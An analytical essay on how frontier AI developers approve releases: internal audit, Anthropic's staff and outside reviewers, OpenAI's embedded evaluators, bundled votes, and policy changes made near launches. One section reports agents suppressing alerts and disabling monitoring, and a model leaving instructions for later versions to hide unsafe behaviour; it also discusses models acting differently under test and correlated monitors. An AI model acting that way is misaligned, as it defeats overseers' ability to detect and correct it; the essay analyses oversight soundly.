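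An audit would help a board that doesn't know how lax a test is. Suppose directors believe that 44% of unsafe models pass, but the true figure is 60%. After a favourable report, there would still be a 13% chance that the model is unsafe, and the directors would refuse approval if they knew this. An auditor could find the mistake by examining how staff chose their tests, which capabilities they left out, and whether laboratory results predict behaviour elsewhere.

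Schuett also wants auditors to attend discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. The people who test a model often built it, and pausing would be very expensive, so they have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could check whether staff keep the company's safety commitments in substance or only formally. They could also be a trusted contact for an employee whose manager ignores a warning.

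Schuett acknowledges several limits of internal audit. Staff may see auditors as a nuisance or fear that they will expose mistakes, and audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months more. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and nobody has yet developed a standard method for combining them.

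More reports can also leave directors less informed. If auditors, safety staff and outside evaluators define risk differently, directors may tire of reading their reports or miss a gap that each group assumes another has covered. Schuett therefore recommends that these groups use common terms and, where appropriate, report jointly.

In 2024, Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. A year later, most of the companies Stelling and colleagues assessed had still published no commitment to involve internal auditors. The internal checks and board committee in the White House Accord resemble Schuett's proposal, but the auditors will be less independent if the executives they check decide their pay and promotions.

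### Staff feedback and outside reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic tries to widen the evidence by letting many people see it. Under its July 2026 policy, it shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. The directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also receive internal feedback, so they can see staff criticisms as well as the executives' conclusions.

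A false claim is harder to hide when many people read it. Suppose each of 200 readers has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting a false claim. If they judge independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it. But the chance would be lower if readers trust the same experts, or if each assumes someone else has checked.

Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose between recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. But the company usually investigates first, so directors may hear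 about an urgent warning only after someone in management has decided it is true.

The policy sets quite demanding standards for external reviewers. They must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone at Anthropic.

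Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continuing to work with it and similar companies. This rule still seems to allow a reviewer that gets most of its income from AI developers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice of reviewer, which gives some protection against executives picking a friendly one.

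External reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

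The main limit on external reviewers is that they start from a report Anthropic wrote. They can find weak arguments and object that evidence is missing, but the policy does not guarantee them access to models or internal records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer did its own work from those that apply independent methods. Anthropic's external review is mostly the first kind. A reviewer could confirm that the report's conclusion follows from its tests without discovering a different test that the model would fail.

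Anthropic may also go a long time without having to arrange an external review, because the requirement applies only to reports that cover highly capable models. Models reach that level if, for example, they could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, and Anthropic itself decides whether they can. Until models reach that level, an external review usually depends on a request from the LTBT, whose trustees learn about the models mainly from Anthropic's regular briefings.

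### Evaluators who work inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do serious harm while staff are using it internally. Much also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings. Testing the finished model may not reveal such harm or any failures in monitoring and response.

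Developers have also controlled what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had changed anything.

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire provide less than that, but they allow much more than testing a finished model.

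Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will see training results and intermediate versions of models, UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because the information might make the company look bad.

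The rules for talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management may therefore prefer to say nothing.

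Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

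Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers dropped a test after a model failed it. If the failed result is in the records Apollo can see, Apollo can report it. If the engineer's word is the only evidence, OpenAI can keep the allegation out of the public report by declining to attest to it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but probably not what. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could still judge the allegation if Apollo were free to brief its members in private. That freedom could matter more to release decisions than the rules on publication.

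The other assessors also have narrower tasks than the September promise suggested. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also notes that none of the four will address what he considers the main question, whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

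Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, with information about how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions. An evaluator with that information could see whether a bad result affects those decisions.

Critics focus on OpenAI's control over access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed, said he had asked colleagues why they were negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

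OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Some limits are reasonable, since outsiders with unrestricted access could leak private data or make a dangerous model easier to steal. The ban on withholding information merely because it is unfavourable is also better than a general right to approve everything an evaluator publishes. But OpenAI decides what counts as a security risk or a trade secret, and the evaluators may be unable to tell whether it has applied those exceptions honestly.

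Better access alone won't make approvals more independent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. A report that appears two months after a release could improve the next decision, but the people who approved that release could not have used it.

### When AI systems produce the evidence

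Safety evidence increasingly comes from AI systems as well as people. Staff and outside evaluators use these systems to search records too long for anyone to read.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack ran into this problem. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

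These were probably ordinary mistakes, but models can also interfere with the evidence. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. UA.News reported that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI discovered and published both problems itself, so its checks caught at least some of this behaviour.

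Anthropic anticipates the same difficulty in its policy, warning that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment while also being able to deceive people and obscure evidence. It recommends that developers in that situation apply very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key findings.

A second AI system is a good check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous actions will get past both, but if the second is a copy of the first and overlooks the same actions, the full 20% will. Directors who receive two favourable analyses should therefore ask whether the same model, or closely related ones, produced them.

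People can check a random sample by hand, but a sample may miss rare events. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions. If investigators checked an AI system's reading of 300 of these and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that it had misread no more than about 1% of them. That could still be about 170 actions, and a model deliberately hiding something might need to conceal only a few.

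## How does bundling change what an approval means?

Suppose a company's managers want to replace a careful safety test with a quicker one. A director values this change at −2 for the company's mission. An investor also offers money, which she values at +5. She would reject the quicker test and accept the money if she voted on them separately. But if the managers combine them in one resolution, she values the package at +3 and approves both.

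This is bundling, and it can happen to an approver who has no ties and complete information. Her approval of the whole resolution rests on its merits. But she is also recorded as approving the quicker test. She accepted it only for a benefit unrelated to testing, so that part of her approval fails the removal test.

An outsider who knew that she valued the money at +5 could infer only that she valued the quicker test at −5 or higher. If she had valued the money at +50, she might have approved the package with almost any change to the tests. Her approval therefore reveals less about the part that matters for safety when the rest of the package is more attractive.

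### Three members and two proposals

On a committee, bundling can pass proposals that most members oppose. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo decide by majority. One proposal is to release a model a month early, and the other is to drop a test that Ben considers useless. Each member honestly estimates what each proposal would do for the company's mission:

| Proposal | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
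| Release early | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Drop the test | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

The package passes without anyone lying or trading favours. Ada thinks the early release does enough good to make up for losing the test, and Ben thinks losing the test does enough good to make up for the early release. If all three are equally good judges, the best estimate of each proposal's value is the average of their figures, which is negative for both, so the package is worse than either proposal alone.

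Two of the three committee members opposed the early release, but outsiders who saw only the 2 to 1 vote would probably conclude that most of the committee supported it.

Requiring everyone to agree would have stopped this package, which Cleo values at −4, but it doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's usual procedure requires approval from two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If one values two plans at +3 and −2 and the other values them at −2 and +3, each would veto one of the plans on its own, yet both gain from approving the pair, which each values at +1. Such a package does more good than harm by their combined estimates, but it can still contain a plan that one of them considers dangerous.

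### The power to write the proposal

The director in the opening example would have done best to split the resolution so she could take the money and keep the careful test, but she could not do so if management controlled what came to a vote. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of control in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, a committee proposes a public budget, and voters can only accept it or reject it in favour of a fixed fallback budget.

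Suppose a typical voter wants a school budget of $5 million and likes other budgets less the further they are from that figure. The committee proposing the budget wants to spend as much as possible. If rejection means a budget of $3 million, the voter will accept up to $7 million, since both are $2 million from her ideal. If rejection means $1 million, she will accept up to $9 million. A worse fallback gives the committee more power, even though the voter's wishes haven't changed.

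The same reasoning applies to a release. Suppose directors think a model needs eight more weeks of testing and executives would prefer none. If refusing approval means losing the launch slot and waiting 26 weeks, directors will approve the model with no extra testing, since zero is closer to eight than 26 is. If they can send the model back for 12 weeks, executives have to offer at least four weeks of testing, because directors would prefer the 12-week delay to anything shorter than that. A board that can impose a moderate delay therefore has more influence than one that can only approve the release or force a long delay.

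Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, directors can also propose amendments. This weakens executives' control of the agenda if directors have enough time and information to draft an alternative. When Anthropic's directors vote on a change to the safety framework, they can presumably hold out for different wording, but they start from a text that the chief executive and the RSO chose.

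### How the law treats bundled shareholder votes

Shareholders are in much the same position as those voters. Most vote by post or online before a meeting, on a form the company wrote, and have no practical way to amend it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission therefore limits bundling on these forms. Its Rule 14a-4 requires a company to list each separate matter and let shareholders vote on each one, even if one is conditional on another. Staff guidance from 2014 allows a company to combine matters that are "inextricably intertwined", and gives the example of lowering the dividend on preferred shares in return for changing their maturity date.

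A hedge fund used the rule against Apple in *Greenlight Capital v. Apple* (2013). Apple had put several amendments to its articles into one proposal. One concerned how shareholders elect directors, and another would have removed the board's power to issue preferred shares without shareholder approval. Greenlight wanted Apple to issue such shares, so it opposed that amendment while supporting others. A federal judge in New York found that Greenlight was likely to win and blocked the vote, and Apple withdrew the proposal.

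Many shareholders dislike staggered boards, on which only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, because such boards protect managers from takeovers. Shareholders had become unwilling to approve them in a separate vote, but managers could negotiate a merger in which the combined company had a staggered board. Shareholders who wanted the merger then had to accept both. In *Bundling and Entrenchment* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk and Ehud Kamar argued that approval of such a merger is little evidence of whether shareholders want the takeover protection.

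Separate votes do not always solve the problem, as the Delaware Court of Chancery recognised in *Sciabacucchi v. Liberty Broadband* (2017). Charter Communications, a cable company, planned to buy two competitors. Its largest shareholder, Liberty Broadband, would receive new shares and extra voting power as part of the financing. Charter's other shareholders voted on Liberty's terms, but the company had made the purchases conditional on their approval. According to the complaint, shareholders who thought Liberty was getting too good a deal still had to accept it or lose two valuable acquisitions.

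The judge called this structural coercion, meaning that people vote yes to avoid a loss that the company's directors built into the arrangement, rather than because they accept the proposal itself. The vote therefore did not give Charter's directors the legal protection that usually comes with a free and informed shareholder vote.

None of this law directly governs a board's vote on a model. Rule 14a-4 covers the forms that companies send to shareholders, and Anthropic's policy gives shareholders no vote on releases or Risk Reports. Courts use the concept of structural coercion to decide how much legal weight a shareholder vote carries. Directors have more ways to protect themselves than shareholders do, since they can question executives, ask for separate resolutions and postpone a decision. Their duties also require them to consider how the company's decisions fit together, so a court would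 expect them to look at the whole package.

In both cases, the judges looked at what voters could have refused without losing something else. An outsider can still examine a board's approval in the same way.

### One approval for a report and everything that follows

Bundling at an AI developer is documented if the company's own rules or statements show that it joined two matters. It is plausible if there is a specific reason to think that one matter affected the approval of the other. If only the dates connect the two matters, they are merely close in time.

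The clearest documented case of bundling is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make a single determination that covers both whether a Risk Report is adequate and "any downstream deployment or development plans". An approver could believe that the report describes the risks accurately but that the risks are too high to go ahead.

When the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have to vote, they vote on the Risk Report as a whole. It contains evidence about each model, an overall estimate of risk, a judgment that the benefits justify that risk, and plans for reducing it later. A director might accept all of this except the judgment about benefits, and Anthropic doesn't say whether she could approve only part of the report.

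One report also covers many models. Suppose directors value three of them at +6, +3 and −2. They would approve the report because the total is +7, although they would have refused the third model on its own. To notice this, they need an assessment of each model, which they may not get if Anthropic groups similar models together.

Outside reviewers have shown that sections of the report can be assessed separately. METR did this with the February 2026 report's section on automated research, and limited its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It made no claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic announced in April.

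Documents show that Anthropic bundles these matters, but it is unknown whether bundling has changed a result. The executives may discuss each plan separately before they sign, and as far as the public record shows, directors have not had to vote on a report under this procedure.

Approvals of models released between Risk Reports are closer to separate decisions. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes test results and was published with the model in May 2026, Anthropic says that the RSO makes the final determination on how a new model affects the latest Risk Report. This separates the question of the new model's effect from other decisions, but gives one person the final say.

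Even then, the assessment of one model can depend heavily on another. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos Preview could not help experts create novel biological weapons enough to reach the threshold in its policy. It considered Opus 4.8 less capable, so it ran only automated tests for these dangers and skipped exercises with human experts. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on 16 of the 21 measures in the card's table of biological results, the same on three and higher on two.

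*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions this shortcut, because the shortcut is safe only if the new model is no more capable in any way that matters. The two exceptions were higher scores on evading the screening of DNA orders (0.457 against 0.088) and on predicting how RNA sequences behave (0.786 against 0.768). Anthropic gave these results little weight. The second difference is tiny, but the first is large enough that a separate expert review would have been worthwhile.

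In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz raised the related worry that a company might hold back its strongest model as too dangerous, then argue that a weaker one needs no extra precautions because the stronger one exists. He did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8, since Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking ability, not its knowledge of biology.

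### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is a documented case of investors tying money to a change in governance. In spring 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors in an earlier round, in October 2024, had reportedly obtained the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years.

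OpenAI's directors therefore had to weigh the new structure together with about $20 billion. They might have approved the structure without the money, but an outsider can't infer that from their approval of the two together. Similarly, Charter's shareholders may not have wanted Liberty's terms.

The condition did not necessarily weaken safety. SoftBank's published terms required OpenAI to restructure, but did not require it to relax its tests or reduce the powers of its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also needed two attorneys general not to object, and they obtained the safety commitments described earlier. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the deadline made OpenAI's fallback worse, so it had more reason to accept the officials' conditions. The investors' bundle may therefore have helped those who wanted stronger oversight.

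The public record doesn't show which of these effects was larger, or whether OpenAI's directors discussed the safety arrangements separately from the financing. The financing's link to the restructuring is documented, but a link to any particular safety decision is only plausible.

### Rule changes shortly before releases

Anthropic has changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times within about two weeks of a major release:

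| New version took effect | Main change | Next major release | Gap | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 8 days | Plausible |
| 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 2 days | Close in time |
| 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated research, and four other changes | Claude Opus 5 | About 2 weeks | Close in time |

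None of these is bundling in the strict sense, because nobody made the two decisions in one vote. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, while executives approve releases. But the chief executive and the RSO take part in both decisions. They propose the new rule, can choose when to propose it, and then apply it. The directors may consider new wording without realising that an upcoming release depends on it.

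#### May 2025: insiders who might steal a model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, which it had not used for any earlier model. These protections included a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that the standard must withstand. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

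Anthropic (2026) describes this change in its public list of versions as a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of amateurs getting help with weapons, which was more likely to come from a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than from theft. In its view, few employees could steal the model, so employees added little to the risk. It also considered theft mostly irrelevant to the danger of AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

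Critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because the company would soon have to meet it. They pointed out that nobody outside knew how many employees the exclusion covered. They also argued that outside hackers often take over an employee's account, so a company that can't defend against its own staff may not be able to defend against criminals either. They acknowledged that Anthropic might have met the old standard all along, perhaps with temporary measures too expensive to keep.

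The suspicion is plausible because the change affected the very standard that Anthropic was about to apply. But the timing could also be innocent, since a company may not examine the details of a standard until it has to apply it, and would then discover any mistakes shortly before the release. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the protections as a precaution, because the company was not sure that Opus 4 needed them. That makes pressure to weaken them less likely, although announcing a standard that the company did not meet would still have been embarrassing.

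#### May 2026: what counts as a dangerous weapons capability

The May 2026 change raised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from "significantly help" to replacing scarce specialists. The new threshold also requires that a well-funded team be able to complete the whole process, from design to use, with the AI's help.

Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. Mowshowitz replied that the new threshold was strictly harder to reach, so the change weakened the policy. He thinks a lack of top specialists is one obstacle among many, and that a state programme might succeed with merely good virologists. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes the change as a revision that raises the threshold.

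The change is less one-sided than either critic suggests, because the new threshold also covers smaller disasters. The old threshold applied only to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19. A model that could replace a top specialist in designing a weapon that damaging would meet the new threshold but not the old one. But the new threshold is harder to reach for a model that helps a great deal without replacing anyone.

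Opus 4.8 probably did not need the threshold change, so the two-day gap is only weak evidence. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview, the stronger model in most respects, to be below the old threshold, and Mowshowitz understood Opus 4.8 to be below it too.

The next release is a better reason for suspicion. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, two weeks after the change, and acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its models may significantly help the people described in the old wording. Some of those models might therefore have met that part of the old threshold. Whether they would have met all of it depends on whether the weapons in question could do far more damage than COVID-19. A link between the new threshold and the June release is plausible, but it is unclear how much Anthropic stood to gain, since crossing the threshold does not by itself block a release.

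The same version revised the rules on when Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new model. This change clearly came from earlier criticism. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* (2026) argued that launch partners had used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company published its analysis on 7 April. It also criticised the policy for not defining a public deployment, and for starting a 30-day deadline only when Anthropic determines that an internal model is risky enough. The July version still starts the deadline at that point.

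#### July 2026: five changes at once

The July version made five changes, tightening some requirements and loosening others. Anthropic must now disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, and may instead share it with as few as 200 people. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. A report's coverage may also end up to 30 days before publication, which gives staff time to finish it properly. The last of the smaller changes lets different outside reviewers examine different sections.

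The most important change was to the threshold for automated research. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, but the tools double it and so keep it steady. Under the new wording, this doesn't cross the threshold, because Anthropic is looking for progress that is getting faster overall. It argued that a steady rate could be expected to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement.

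That threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, which can trigger an external review and some of Anthropic's promises to delay development. Changing one definition therefore changed when several other rules apply. A director who supported the new rule on redactions but disliked this definition would have had reason to ask for separate votes. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether the directors voted on the five changes together.

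There is no specific evidence that Opus 5 needed any of them. Several concern how Anthropic prepares its Risk Reports, and it published one in August, so that deadline explains the timing at least as well as the release does.

#### How surprising is the timing?

When a company often changes its rules and often releases models, a rule change will fairly often fall close to a release. In May 2026, Mowshowitz put the time between Anthropic's releases at about a month and a half. A rule change that fell at random in a 45-day interval would have a 31% chance of landing in the last 14 days. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July, so by chance one or two should have come in the two weeks before a release. The versions of 2 April and 26 May clearly did, and the July version is borderline. The April version came five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

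A two-day gap would happen by chance only about 4% of the time for any one change, but Anthropic had a practical reason to finish a new version before publishing a long system card that applied it.

### When matters belong together

Bundling can also protect safety, because some decisions make sense only together. Suppose releasing a model would bring 10 of benefit but 12 of expected harm, for a net value of −2. A safeguard would prevent the harm but restrict use, reducing the benefit by 3, so releasing the model with the safeguard is worth +7. If directors approve the release on Monday because they expect the safeguard, then reject the safeguard on Tuesday because it restricts use too much, the model is released without it, which is the worst outcome. A single vote on the release and the safeguard together avoids this.

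Anthropic, for example, deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all questions about biology blocked, which let it offer the model to users in other fields, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. An approver might reasonably approve Fable 5 with the block but refuse it without. If approvers had voted on the model separately from the block, they would have been voting on a version that nobody planned to release.

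Changes to a safety framework can be linked in the same way. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the implied promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund see the additions partly as compensation for the lost promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as keeping what had worked while adding transparency and accountability. Anthropic could have introduced the reports and kept the promise, but the two changes were not entirely separate. If admitting a high risk had still obliged Anthropic to pause, the reports might have been less candid.

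Combining proposals can also let a committee approve worthwhile projects that would fail separately. Suppose Ada values one safety project at +5 while Ben and Cleo value it at −2, and Ben values another at +5 while Ada and Cleo value it at −2. Each project has a total value of +1 but fails 2 to 1 on its own. Together they are worth +3 each to Ada and Ben and −4 to Cleo, so the package passes 2 to 1 with a total value of +2.

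### Telling linked matters from unrelated ones

An approver can test whether two matters are linked by comparing their combined value with the sum of their separate values. The quicker safety test (−2) and the investor's money (+5) are worth +3 together, which equals the sum, so neither makes the other better or worse. The release is worth −2 alone and the safeguard is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth +7. This is 9 more than the sum of their separate values, which is a good reason to decide on them together.

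A condition can make unrelated matters look linked, as when an investor will fund a company only if it adopts a quicker test. The approver should therefore ask whether the link would remain if nobody insisted on it. The link between the money and the test would not, whereas a safeguard would still reduce a model's danger regardless of what anyone demanded.

Under this standard, OpenAI's restructuring was partly linked. The old structure limited how much investors could earn, so SoftBank had reason to want it replaced before paying the full amount. That reason doesn't apply to safety oversight. A director could have agreed that the money depended on new financial terms and still asked for a separate decision on the safety committee's powers.

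The merits of a danger threshold shouldn't depend on which model comes next. If Anthropic's new definition describes dangerous help with weapons more accurately than the old one, it would be better even with no release planned. Preparing a release may expose a flaw in the old definition, but the approver should be able to explain that flaw without mentioning the release.

### Separate votes and what they cost

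The simplest remedy is to vote separately on unrelated matters. For a Risk Report, Anthropic's directors could vote first on whether it describes the risks accurately, then on the plans for each group of similar models. Williams and Freund make a similar proposal, that the board sign off on releasing models above a certain level of capability.

Separate votes help only if approvers can refuse one matter without losing the other. If an investor insists on a package, the board could first record how it would vote on the safety change if the funding were already secured, and then vote on the whole package. Outsiders could then see from the published record whether the board accepted a change it opposed in order to get the money. If the board would be embarrassed to publish this, it has a reason to reconsider the deal.

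Members can still trade votes. Ada could promise to support dropping the test if Ben supports the early release. Both proposals would then pass separately by 2 to 1. Outsiders reading the minutes would see a majority for each proposal, which would look more reassuring than a vote on the package. Asking members to record their reasons makes such a bargain harder to hide, but Ada could invent a reason.

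Refusing a package can also mean losing a net benefit. In the opening example, a board that insists on keeping the careful test may lose an investment and end up with nothing instead of +3. Voting on items separately also takes more time, and part-time directors may give each vote less thought. A board that votes separately on ten small matters could easily miss the one that needed a long discussion.

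For rule changes, Anthropic could get most of the benefit with less effort by judging the next model under both the old and the new wording. Mowshowitz hoped the company would say so openly if a model ever crossed the old threshold but not the new one. He had argued on thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that openly breaking a commitment is better than silently changing it just before a release.

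A stricter rule would apply any loosening only to models released at least 90 days later. Opus 4 would then have had to meet the old security standard, and Anthropic would have judged Fable 5 by the old weapons threshold. The delay would be harmful if the old rule made models less safe or held back a useful model for no good reason. The board could waive the delay in those cases if it voted on the waiver separately and published its reasons before the release.

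## How do deadlines, money and publicity affect approvals?

Once a company announces a launch date, everyone who must approve the model has a reason unrelated to safety to say yes. Customers expect the product, staff have planned around the date, and somebody would have to explain a delay.

A release date can also make approvers more likely to ask whether there is enough reason to stop the release, rather than whether the model is ready. Both questions lead to the same decision when the evidence is complete, but under a tight deadline it often isn't.

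Suppose a company develops 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe. Four weeks of testing would classify all of them correctly, but one week leaves many cases open:

| Result after one week | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be safe | 50 | 0 |
| Shown to be unsafe | 0 | 8 |
| Still unclear | 30 | 12 |

An approver who asks whether each model is ready releases 50 models, all safe, and keeps testing the 42 unclear ones. One who asks whether there is reason to stop releases all 92, including 12 that are unsafe. The deadline therefore does harm both by leaving more cases unclear and by leading approvers to treat unclear cases as safe.

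The careful approver delays 30 safe models by three more weeks, and the people who would have used them lose out. An approver can legitimately weigh that loss. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing brings more confidence that a launch is safe. To apply the removal test, the approver asks whether she would still approve the release today if the company could move the date without anyone noticing.

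### The Challenger launch

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described a reversal of this kind in its 1986 report. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal badly in the cold, and they did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

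NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers approved the launch over their engineers' objections. The next day, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

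Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, the opposite of the usual practice. They could not prove it that evening, partly because the discussion focused on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Four cold flights were too few to prove that a fifth would fail, but they were a good reason to doubt that the shuttle was ready.

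The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' advice.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that officials demanded data for technical claims, as they usually did. If she is right, some of them might have approved the launch even without a schedule to keep. But pressure to keep flying had helped form the habits that made the risk look acceptable.

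### GPT-4o and Bard

Two accounts from AI companies, one from 2024 and one from 2023, describe similar pressure. They may not describe how the companies work today.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first big test of the company's new *Preparedness Framework*. According to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, then fitted the tests into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to meet the date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

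A member of OpenAI's preparedness team acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed", but said one week was enough to complete the tests. His team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that work could begin as soon as the model arrived. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that there would be little time to analyse the results. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. Soon after the launch, OpenAI had said in a statement about its safety practices that more than 70 external experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks.

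OpenAI had a fallback plan, which is the best point in its favour. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The launch could therefore have gone ahead without the newest version, losing only the improvements made since the earlier one. Staff also expected the model to pass, and none of the people quoted claimed that OpenAI ignored a dangerous result. But the company had set the date before the SAG knew how much analysis the results would need.

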